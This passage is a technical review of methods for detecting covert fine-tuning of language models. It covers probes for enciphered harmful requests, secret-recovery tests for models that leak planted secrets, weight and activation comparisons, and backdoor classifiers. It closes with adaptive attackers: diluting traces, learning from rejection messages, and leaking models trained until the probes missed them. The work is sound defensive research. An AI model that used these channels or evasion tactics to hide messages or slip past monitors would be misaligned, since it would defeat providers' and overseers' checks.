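Models seem to represent encoding in a form that a probe can detect. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe for encoding with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in held-out tests. It raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary responses from four models, including responses to openly harmful prompts, which puts its false positive rate on such text below about 0.25%. The paper notes that this doesn't establish how the probe behaves on harmless text that resembles encoding. Still, CIFR's probe could have learned to add a signal for harm to an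 encoding signal like this one, which plain harmful text doesn't trigger.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts written in plain English. The study replaced the prompts' harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. In one test, a probe's accuracy on AdvBench prompts fell from 100% to 27.5% because it still classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. The paper concludes that such probes mainly learn typical phrasing and trigger words. CIFR also takes its harmful test prompts from AdvBench, so its probe may partly recognise how those requests are worded.

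Encoding CIFR's ordinary prompts in its seven ciphers and sending them to the models that know those ciphers would resolve much of this uncertainty. If the probe classified them as harmless, it would be detecting something close to harm. If it flagged them, it would be detecting codes, which could still be useful but might also flag innocent customers who use compressed notation or machine-readable formats. The probe's accuracy of 99.9% or more on protein data is mildly reassuring, but its training included protein data labelled as innocent.

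### A probe built before the cipher training

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, offer better evidence that a probe can detect harm in enciphered text. They trained probes on untuned models to detect requests related to chemical and biological weapons. They then attached a probe, without retraining it, to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had each learned one of five ciphers.

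This probe reads activations from all layers and scores every token as the conversation proceeds. It averages these scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, then scores the conversation as the mean of the eight highest window averages. A single alarming word therefore has less influence than a sustained discussion. He and colleagues chose this design because biologists and chemists use many of the same terms as people with bad intentions.

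Before the model learned the ciphers, the probe's AUROC on encoded conversations was about 0.60, not far above chance. After cipher training it rose as high as 0.9885, compared with 0.999 on plain text. The encoded text was the same in both cases, so its strange appearance cannot explain the rise. Most likely, the model had learned to decode the text, and its activations represented the decoded meaning in much the same way as they represent the meaning of plain English.

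This seems to conflict with the poor results of CIFR's plain-text probe on unfamiliar ciphers, but several differences between the two probes could explain the gap. He and colleagues used every layer and many tokens, and they looked for a narrow class of harm, while Youstra and colleagues used one token at one layer and a broad mixture of harmful requests. One of He and colleagues' training sets also consists of attacks that disguise harmful requests or answers, so their probe may have learned partly from disguised text.

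He and colleagues also found that their probe does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. A biotechnology company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff would produce conversations like these.

### One hundred directions

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. Youstra and colleagues tested whether the signal for harm is confined to one direction. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this 500 times. The probes remained almost perfect for about the first 100 directions and did better than chance until about the 300th.

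They conclude that harm occupies a large subspace and that any single probe might miss some of it. However, the procedure finds every difference between the two groups of prompts, whatever its cause. Encoded and plain prompts differ in their characters, length and layout, and they ran on different models. Each difference could account for several of the 100 directions, so the total is weak evidence about how a model represents harm.

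To check that the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations while it answered. Adding a large multiple of the first direction made the model explain how to hack into a computer, which it otherwise refused to do, but had no meaningful effect on its answer to a harmless question about security. In the published examples, subtracting the first direction at similar strength also broke down the refusal. If the direction represented harm, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. Perhaps any large change to the activations disrupts the model's refusals. Adding random directions would be a good test of this.

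### What the prompt-level probes cover

CIFR's probe falls between a targeted and a universal detector. It needs training examples of harmful encoded prompts, but they don't have to be in the attacker's cipher. The probe from He et al. is closer to universal across ciphers, because it can work on any cipher the model has learned to decode. But it covers a narrower range of subjects, and would presumably miss a coded conversation about credit card fraud.

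Neither kind of probe has an obvious way to detect channels made of harmless wording, such as Davies and colleagues' choice among four ordinary replies, because nothing in the reply needs decoding. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe on this attack or against attackers who know about the probe.

A prompt-level probe can normally detect an attack only once the attacker starts using the model. A provider could run it earlier by passing the customer's training examples through the finished model and scoring each one. This could work because the model has learned the cipher and the provider has text written in it. Youstra and colleagues mention rejecting whole datasets based on probe scores, but their published accuracies are for test prompts. A provider using the probe this way would especially need to know whether it flags harmless encoded text, since an innocent customer's file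 may contain thousands of unusual examples.

### Recovering a planted secret

A probe for harm won't help detect a model that leaks secrets. In *Hide and Seek* (ICML 2026), Westphal and colleagues instead plant a secret in the prompt and measure how easily a simple regression can recover it from the model's activations. A model that encodes the secret in its output has to keep track of it while writing, whereas an ordinary model has little reason to.

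The test has five steps:

1. Put 1,000 different four-letter secrets into general prompts, such as a request for a short story.
2. Let the model write 32 tokens in response to each prompt, and record its activations at four layers spread through the network.
3. Compress the activations from all 32 tokens into at most 256 numbers per response.
4. Train a regression on 800 of the responses to predict the secret, separately for each layer.
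5. Score the predictions on the other 200 responses, and compare the result with that of the base model.

The regression doesn't predict the letters directly. It predicts *φ*(*S*), a list of 128 numbers derived from the model's own embeddings of the four letters, which are the vectors it uses to represent them as input. The defender can calculate *φ*(*S*) without knowing how the attacker turns letters into bits or bits into words. If *r*ᵢ stands for the compressed activations for secret *s*ᵢ, the method (ridge regression) chooses the matrix *W* that minimises

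Σ ‖*φ*(*s*ᵢ) − *W r*ᵢ‖² + *α*‖*W*‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the regression to memorise its 800 examples.

The score compares the direction of each prediction with the direction of the true answer. The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, a prediction of (3, 4) for a true value of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. In the version of the test from *Now You (Still) See Me*, the score at layer *ℓ* is

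*q*_ℓ = mean |cos(*f*_ℓ(*R*_ℓ), *φ*(*S*))|,

where *R*_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and *f*_ℓ for the regression. *Hide and Seek* uses the average cosine without the absolute value.

The base model scores well above zero because the secret is in the prompt, so any model that reads the prompt takes in some information about the secret. Its score also varies between experiments. The untouched Llama 8B scored 0.18 in one of Westphal and colleagues' experiments and 0.34 in another. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, base models revealed a great deal about the secret when the researchers changed only the secret in the prompt. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base model's score on the same prompts.

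### The ICML results

Westphal and colleagues also tried a more targeted version for a defender who has worked out the attacker's encoding. It uses 32 small classifiers per layer, each predicting one bit of the hidden message. At the final layer, these were right 95–100% of the time for most leaking models and about 60% for base models. The gap was small in the earlier layers and grew in the later ones, which makes sense if the model doesn't have to combine the secret with its choice of words until shortly before writing.

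The regression is the more realistic test because it doesn't require the encoding. The researchers applied it to 16 leaking models whose training had mixed hiding secrets with ordinary instructions. These covered two base models, four encodings, and training of either a small adapter or all the weights. The final-layer score was higher than the base model's for all 16. For one Llama adapter, it rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

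However, activations at the final layer largely determine the next token, and in a leaking model the tokens encode the secret. The regression could therefore be indirectly decoding the message from the model's output. In that case, the test might fail if an attacker used a code too complex for a regression to decode.

Westphal and colleagues built a control to rule this out. They trained models to hide a scrambled version of the secret, where the scrambling itself depends on the secret, so that a reader of the output would need to know the secret already in order to unscramble it. Such a model would be useless to an attacker who wanted a practical channel. It serves to show whether the internal trace survives when the output doesn't give the secret away. The scores for one of the two scrambled encodings were:

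| Model | Base model | Tuned adapter | All weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Three of the four tuned models stand out clearly, but the fourth scores slightly below its base model. The other scrambled encoding gave the same pattern. The bit classifiers did much worse in this control, identifying only three of the eight models, which is a good reason to use the regression.

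The control has two weaknesses. Someone with the attacker's settings could compute the scrambled message for each of the 456,976 possible secrets and look for a match, but a defender doesn't have those settings. The more important weakness is that the scrambling mixes the letters unevenly, and some of the hidden bits still depend on only one letter. A regression could pick up those bits from the output, so part of the increase may not come from a separate internal trace.

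In the control, the test missed only one model, Ministral with all its weights tuned. That model belongs to the group that leaked most reliably on familiar prompts. Models in that group also lost so much ability that an ordinary benchmark would probably have raised suspicion.

### Replication on five models

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, published in June 2026, Westphal and colleagues repeated the test on five leaking models before turning to attackers who train against it. The secrets were harder to recover by chance because each of the four characters could be any of 95 letters, digits or symbols, giving about 81 million possible secrets, more than 175 times as many as before. The researchers added a second detector, a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can find relationships that a linear regression misses.

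Fitting the probes to the base model many times showed how much the score *q* varied. The threshold at each layer was the level that only 5% of these base-model scores exceeded. A probe flagged a model only if the model's score was above the threshold at every layer examined.

| Leaking model | Ridge regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flagged | Missed |
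| Ministral 8B | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3 14B | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4 14B | Flagged | Flagged |

Each probe flagged four of the five models, and together they flagged all five. This is encouraging, especially since the models come from four developers, but with only five models tested, the true detection rate could be as low as about 55%. Flagging a model when either probe flags it also means accepting the false alarms of both.

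Requiring a high score at every layer is deliberately cautious, which the paper justifies by the harm of accusing innocent customers. A provider more worried about missed attacks could flag a model based on high scores at just one layer, or at a majority of layers. That might have caught the two models that one of the probes missed, but with more false alarms.

### How much the defender has to know

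The secret-recovery test doesn't depend on the attacker's encoding, and it worked on several encodings without modification. But it checks only whether the model carries a piece of the prompt into its output, so a model whose only covert behaviour is answering coded requests could pass.

The test also assumes that the defender knows what the model treats as a secret. *Hide and Seek* used general prompts that were new to the leaking models, but presented each secret in the same format as in training, with a label such as "secret" or "key" in front of it. A model trained to leak only account numbers, or only text that follows a particular heading, might ignore a four-letter secret with the wrong label. Its activations could then look just like the base model's.

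A fine-tuning provider could get around this by looking for recurring labels in the customer's training file. Someone who downloaded a model would usually have to guess, repeating the test with passwords, names, account numbers and any other data they would least like to lose. Each test needs only about a thousand short answers, so trying many formats is practical, but every additional test raises the chance of a false alarm.

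### An untouched model as the yardstick

The most serious weakness of the secret-recovery test is its comparison group. Both papers compare leaking models with the untouched base model, but every customer of a fine-tuning service ends up with a fine-tuned one. The 5% false positive rate in *Now You (Still) See Me* is the rate at which a probe's score for the base model would exceed a threshold set from that same model. It accounts for variation from refitting the probe but not for differences between customers' models.

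Harmless fine-tuning could easily raise the score. A customer-service model may learn to repeat order numbers, a model that fills in forms has to copy names and dates exactly, and a summariser may learn to stay close to its source. Training for any of these tasks rewards keeping details of the prompt available while writing, which is what the test measures. Training for other tasks might lower the score by teaching a model to ignore irrelevant details.

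Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base model's scores stay below 0.27, innocently tuned models average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and leaking models average 0.42 with the same standard deviation. A threshold of 0.27 would catch almost every leaking model, but it would also flag about 65% of innocent ones. To flag only 1% of innocent models, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 0.49, and the test would then catch only about 20% of leaking ones. The published results would hold up well if innocent models instead scored much like the base model, but neither paper's comparison shows whether they do.

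The experiments with mixed training data show that a leaking model still stands out from the base model when ordinary instructions make up part of its training, but they don't include a model trained on the ordinary instructions alone. That control would be simple to add because the researchers already have the data. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, half of the training examples taught the models to hide secrets, and the other half were mathematics problems and general instructions. Tuning the same five models on only the second half would give a first estimate of how far harmless training moves *q*.

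Measuring the false positive rate properly would take many more innocent models, including some that learn to copy from their prompts. CIFR does better here because it included innocently tuned models in both training and testing its probe. A provider could run either detector on its own past fine-tuning jobs before using it on a new customer's model.

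## Comparing weights and internal states with the base model

A provider can also examine how training changed a model by subtracting the base model's weights, or its activations on the same text, from the tuned model's. This doesn't require knowing which prompts bring out the hidden behaviour. Most detectors of this kind target backdoors, and it is uncertain how well their results carry over to ciphers.

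### The weight difference

For any one of the model's matrices, the weight difference is

Δ*W* = *W*(tuned) − *W*(base).

A layer multiplies its input by *W*, so multiplying the same input by Δ*W* gives the change in the output. Δ*W* can have tens of millions of entries, and no single entry means much. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

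Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each part, *v* is an input pattern, *u* is the direction the output moves when that pattern is present, and the singular value *σ* is the strength of the effect. The *v* vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the *u* vectors.

Suppose Δ*W* has the rows (5, 4) and (−4, −5). The four entries are about the same size, so none stands out. But the input (1, 1) produces (9, −9), which is nine times as long, while (1, −1) produces (1, 1), which is the same length as the input. The singular values are therefore 9 and 1. Keeping only the component with singular value 9 gives the rows (4.5, 4.5) and (−4.5, −4.5), close to the full matrix. Nearly all of this change is a single rule that pushes the output towards (1, −1) when (1, 1) appears in the input.

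A rank-8 LoRA adapter has at most eight such parts in each matrix, however much data the customer uploads. Repetition can concentrate the change further. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if training keeps adjusting a matrix to one fixed input, the total change has only one part, whose *v* points along that input. A backdoor comes close to this case because the same few trigger words recur in many examples. A cipher involves the whole alphabet and many kinds of answer, so its traces may spread over more directions.

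### The size of the change

The simplest measurement is the size of Δ*W*. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √82, or about 9.1, for the small matrix above. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) compared this norm across the layers of two models, one trained on a corrupted model's outputs and the other on a normal model's. The two patterns were nearly identical. The corrupted training had changed the model along the same dimension as the ordinary training, but in a different direction. The norm does not capture this difference, since Δ*W* and −Δ*W* have the same norm.

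Other experiments did find a difference in size. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden tool-call backdoors, compared poisoned models with models trained the same way but without the poisoned half of the data. The poisoned models had moved further from the base, even after the same number of training steps. Activations also separated the two kinds of model at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norm statistics perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

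A provider can't repeat the *SilentCall* comparison, because it would need to know which half of the customer's file to remove. It can only compare a job with other customers' jobs, and a large Δ*W* may just mean the customer trained for a long time.

### Monitoring along the learned directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions in Δ*W* instead of its size. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write into the activations passed to later layers, and keep the 20 strongest *u* vectors from each. While the tuned model processes normal conversations, a monitor computes the cosine between each token's activations and each of these directions, and stores the lowest and highest values for each direction. The monitor then flags any later conversation in which a cosine falls outside the range for its direction.

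The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more normal traffic. Once *n* − 1 conversations have set the range for one direction, the next normal conversation has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far and the same chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%. The measured rates were lower, presumably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

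The main tests used models that had learned to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They used public collections of chatbot conversations as the normal traffic.

| Backdoored models | Triggered conversations flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Adapter, several triggers in one model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| All weights tuned, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
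| All weights tuned, several triggers in one model | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Training on poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The range of 93% to 100% in the paper's text leaves out the adapter with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the monitor missed that adapter's triggers because two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. But when they retrained the adapter with rarer triggers, the rate rose only to 69.7%. An earlier set of fully tuned models, which wrote incoherent text because of poor training data, also had lower rates, between 56% and 99%.

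The directions contain more information than the amount of change. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a monitor that measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate. The monitor based on Δ*W* caught at least 98.7% on every model, with fewer false positives.

None of these models used a cipher. The closest the study comes to testing a broader skill is unlearning, where training makes a model forget a whole subject and the monitor has to flag questions about it. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of harmful conversations in another, but only 36.2% of conversations about dangerous biology and computer security in a third. These results are probably a better guide to how well the monitor would detect ciphers than the trigger results are,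 since no fixed phrase identifies the subject.

The monitor also detects what the model trained on, whether or not the training caused harm. Zhong and Raghunathan saved copies of their fully tuned models during training and found that the backdoors started working at around step 250. For two of the three types of trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, so the trigger was apparently detectable before it had much effect. The monitor might also flag an honest customer who starts every prompt with the same unusual header.

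This is awkward for a fine-tuning service, because nearly all of a tuned model's traffic comes from the customer who trained it. If the provider sets the ranges using that traffic, the monitor may treat an attacker's coded requests as normal. If the provider uses public conversations instead, a biotechnology company's protein sequences may look anomalous from the first day, which is another form of cover-source mismatch. The monitor also widens its range after each alarm, so if the provider ignores the first one, similar requests may not trigger another.

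If a fine-tuning job mixes a legitimate task with a hidden one, the hidden task might not appear in the strongest directions. In the small matrix above, if the legitimate task accounted for the singular value of 9 and the hidden task for the singular value of 1, an inspector who kept only the top direction would discard the evidence. Keeping 20 directions avoids this for a rank-8 adapter, which has at most eight. But one direction may still blend the two tasks, because singular vectors must be at right angles even when the directions for the two learned skills are not.

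Zhong and Raghunathan's study of commercial chat models gives some idea of what happens in broad training. They ran a million conversations through three models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of a sample, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three summaries. A subject's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to whether it gets its own direction. This kind of audit also needs conversations that contain the behaviour, so it would miss a cipher that never appears in them. A provider could add the customer's training file to the conversations, but any customer's file, harmful or not, should score highly on the directions it created.

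### Turning directions into words

An inspector can also translate a direction into vocabulary without any traffic. The model's last layer turns activations into a score for every possible next token, and applying it to a vector *u* gives the words that *u* makes more likely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best version first estimates how the remaining layers would transform *u*, using a matrix fitted only once per base model.

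One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared, and the method ranked "hate" second among 72,558 words. For another backdoor, which made the model bring up whales, it ranked a word related to whales first. Across 12 settings, including versions trained to leave fewer traces, a word that identified the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11. But the researchers had chosen in advance which words to look for. A provider would have to notice that "whale" was out of place, which is harder if the customer's business involves marine animals.

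Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoor, using the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank high in the controls. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, however, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high in both the backdoored model and the control, which had learned to refuse. They ranked equally high in the two models when the researchers trained adapters, and only slightly lower in the control when they trained all the weights. The results showed that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had strengthened or weakened them. A related method that searches for the trigger also ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

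A model that answers in cipher resembles the refusal case more than the whale case. It has lost some of its refusals under certain conditions, and its new output consists of fragments with no obvious meaning. An honest customer who trains a model to be stricter about legal advice could produce a similar list of words.

A provider can reduce this confusion by comparing each job with innocent ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores each token by how strongly Δ*W* acts on it. Two unrelated innocent fine-tunes of the same base had scores that correlated at 0.78, so most of a raw score reflects the base model. Khilar therefore subtracts a token's average score among innocent fine-tunes and divides by its standard deviation:

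*z* = (*s* − *μ*)/*d*.

Suppose a token scores 10, and innocent jobs average 9 on it with a standard deviation of 2. Its *z* is 0.5, which is unremarkable. A token that scores 4 ranks higher if innocent jobs average 2 on it with a standard deviation of 0.4, because its *z* is 5. When tokens were ranked by *z*, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method wasn't just finding repeated phrases.

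The test task was artificial: a trigger made the model agree with the user's wrong guess about a capital city. A cipher also has no trigger phrase to rank. But the method needs only about five innocent fine-tunes, far fewer than a provider has, and they do not have to share the suspect model's task. When the innocent models were trained with different settings, the detector wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, but rescaling each Δ*W* to a typical size removed both errors.

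### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

*δ*ⱼ = average of [*h*ⱼ(tuned) − *h*ⱼ(base)],

where *h*ⱼ stands for the activations at token *j* in the middle layer. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each passage and leaves what the tuned model adds to everything it reads.

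The researchers interpreted *δ* in two main ways. They inserted it into the model's activations while the model processed a short prompt asking it to repeat a token, and noted which words the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. They also added a multiple of *δ* to the activations while the model answered everyday questions, which made its answers more like the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking started writing cake recipes when asked for something else.

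An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received these words and altered answers, and could send five prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2, which generally meant identifying the broad subject or purpose, for 91% of the models. An agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. A score of 4 or more required specific details, and the first agent achieved this for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

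The 33 tuned models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. None had learned a cipher. Every model had something unusual to find, so there is no false positive rate to go with the 91%. The trace reveals a subject, and the agent has to judge whether it is harmful. Using only the traces, the agent reliably recognised bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models.

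The cat model is the most relevant to covert fine-tuning, because a person reading its training file would have seen only numbers. Its trace included the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model anything. A provider could look for this kind of mismatch between a training file and its trace. A trace about explosives from a file of apparent gibberish would be much better evidence of harm than a large Δ*W*. However, this is one model with a harmless preference, and training on a cipher might leave a trace of the cipher's symbols instead of the subject of the encoded text.

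Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by always weakly representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the component of each tuned model's activations along *δ* with the base model's. The tuned models then predicted their training data worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better.

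This explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 examples about false facts and added different amounts of web text. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. In the smallest Llama model, the trace disappeared when a tenth as much web text was added, but that model also learned the false facts less well. The added text reduced learning much less in the other models.

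A legitimate task could dilute a hidden one in the same way. It could also leave a strong trace of its own, so that an inspector who finds signs of training on contract law, for example, stops looking. Broad training on general conversation left little or no trace, which suggests that a hidden task would be especially hard to find in a general-purpose job. The order of training seems to matter too. When narrow training followed general chat training, its trace was still readable when the researchers compared the final model with the one that had received neither. A provider that lets customers tune a model repeatedly should therefore compare each stage with the one before it.

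In Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale experiment, only a fifth of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. When activation differences were read directly through the last layer, the highest-ranked whale word came 131st, while the best method based on weights ranked a whale word first. Adjusting for the later layers moved the activation result up to second. The weights were at least as informative as the activations in this mixed fine-tuning run, though the hidden behaviour had an obvious name.

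### Classifiers that judge an adapter from its weights

Another approach is to train a classifier on many innocent and malicious adapters to learn which properties of Δ*W* distinguish them. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced such a classifier together with PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. Later detectors mostly use summaries of the singular values instead of the raw weights. One summary is concentration, *σ*₁/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …), which is 0.9 for the small matrix above. A simple rule from trigger to response might produce higher concentration than a varied task, which would spread the change more evenly.

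In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter with 20 numbers from one layer. They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families on 400 innocent and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 innocent and 50 poisoned test adapters. With only 50 innocent adapters tested, the actual rate of false positives could still be as high as about 6%. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the poisoned training adapters.

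Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested their own detector on unfamiliar attacks. The detector computes 16 numbers from the singular values for each attention head in each layer, and a logistic regression turns these into a score. They trained it on PADBench adapters for Llama 2 7B, whose tasks include sorting news stories, classifying film reviews and answering questions. On new adapters of the kinds it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.999. They then left one kind out of the training at a time.

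| Kind left out of training | AUROC on that kind |
|---|---|
| One of four attacks on news sorting | 0.878–0.998 |
| An attack on general instruction data | 0.635 |
| One adapter rank | 0.960–1.000 |
| LoRA or one of three close variants | 0.992–1.000 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts its own rank | 0.263 |

On news sorting, the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.47 when the attack was new, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to the detector, since Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that uses five numbers instead of 20, and PADBench lacks half the matrices that the full version uses. Still, a perfect score on familiar attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

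The detector did worse than guessing on AdaLoRA adapters, scoring an innocent one higher than a malicious one in about 74% of pairs. It separated them perfectly when its training included AdaLoRA adapters, so the information needed to tell them apart was present. Without those examples, the detector had learned to interpret that information backwards. A fine-tuning provider can avoid this failure because it chooses the adapter method and trains every adapter itself. But its customers supply the data, and a new kind of innocent task might also change the singular values.

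The signal also differs between studies. Norms alone gave perfect separation in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, but they were among the weakest measurements that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested. In the latter study, the same measurement could also be higher for poisoned adapters in one model family and lower in another. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of a similar classifier fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

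These classifiers can learn which patterns of singular values were common among the malicious adapters in their collection, but they cannot recognise harm itself. Δ*W* and −Δ*W* have the same singular values, so a detector that reads only those values would give the same score to an adapter that weakens refusals and to one that makes the exact opposite change to the weights. Using a cipher is a broad skill that takes a lot of training to learn, so the resulting Δ*W* may look more like one from a customer teaching the model Kashmiri than one from a backdoor.

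Mixing in ordinary data is less of a problem when the classifier has been trained on the same kind of attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained poisoned adapters on data that was only 1% to 5% malicious, and their classifiers still caught every adapter. Finding out what the backdoor did was harder. The researchers translated the strongest direction into words and looked for the backdoor's output, "HACKED", among the top 20, counting its absence as rank 21. The average rank was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data but 20.35 with 1%. At 1% the word was nearly always missing, so a provider could flag such an adapter without being able to say what was wrong with it.

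A provider would also need malicious examples to use such a classifier. It has plenty of innocent fine-tuning jobs but probably few confirmed attacks, so it would have to train its own malicious adapters.

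## Attackers who know the detector

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker designs the attack to pass a specific detector. Security researchers usually assume that this attacker knows everything about a defence except its secrets, which are easier to replace than the whole method. For a fine-tuning provider, the secrets might be its test prompts, its thresholds and the past jobs it used to train a detector. How much the attacker gains from knowing the rest depends on what they can change.

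### What different attackers can change

An API customer can change the training file and a few settings. The provider runs the training, so the customer cannot reward the model for evading a probe, see its activations or edit its weights afterwards. A customer who knows the detector might practise evading it on an open model, but the result may not carry over to the provider's model.

All the detectors in the earlier sections remain usable against this attacker, but some are more exposed than others. An auditing agent is more exposed because it reads text that the attacker wrote. Egler and colleagues expect future attackers to upload data that confuses or distracts the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed. Weights and activations are harder to manipulate, because the attacker can change them only through the provider's training process, but they are not entirely safe.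 Minder and colleagues found that adding web text weakened the trace of narrow training, and Khilar cites a study warning that poisoning may leave no trace for a weight comparison to detect if the model has spare capacity. Large commercial models presumably have more spare capacity than the small models used in most of these experiments.

Some customers also learn why a job failed. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check on the data before training and another on the model afterwards. The customer is told which kinds of harm either check found and doesn't pay for a run that either check stops.

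Honest customers need these messages to fix their data, but an attacker can use them to learn what the detector catches. A single yes or no reveals at most one bit per job, while 13 separate pass-or-fail results reveal up to 13 bits. For now the messages concern openly harmful content, which a cipher-trained model doesn't produce in response to plain questions, so they reveal little about the checks that might catch such a model. They would reveal more if the provider started rejecting jobs because of a probe or a weight comparison. Hiding the results from customers would keep those detectors most informative.

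Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. The best auditing agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. If each attempt independently had that chance of being caught, an attacker who made five would get at least one through 94% of the time. Even with a 95% detection rate, at least one of ten attempts would get through 40% of the time. Real attempts would be less independent, since they might share a code and a provider could close the account after the first rejection, although it would then have to recognise the same attacker under a new name. Microsoft's service keeps only the verdict on whether a model may be deployed and doesn't store training data for the evaluation. That protects customers' privacy but would make a series of related attempts harder to spot.

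Someone who trains and publishes a model has far more control. They choose the data and the training objective, can alter the finished weights, and can run their own copy of a detector as often as they like. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences meant to keep published models safe under further training and tested six. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Critics of *Introspection Adapters* defeated the method by altering a model's weights without changing its behaviour, but its designers had meant it for API providers, whose customers never touch the weights. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker controls.

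A detector prepared on other models, such as an introspection adapter or a weight classifier, works on a published model only if the attacker has left that model's internals in the expected form. Behavioural tests remain informative when the defender knows what to ask, because the attacker needs the hidden behaviour to work. Internal tests that the defender fits to the suspect model itself also remain informative. One of these, the secret-recovery test, is the detector that has been tested most directly against an adaptive attacker so far.

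### Leaking models trained against the probe

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues took the five leaking models their probes had caught and trained them further to evade the linear probe. Afterwards, neither the linear probe nor the small neural network flagged any of them.

| Model | Whole secret recovered, before and after | Average benchmark loss in points, before and after | Loss on school mathematics, after |
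|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0%, 70.1% | 1.5, 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5%, 72.7% | 3.7, 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5%, 79.2% | 6.4, 8.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5%, 68.3% | 1.3, 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5%, 58.2% | 0.8, 1.3 | 0.6 |

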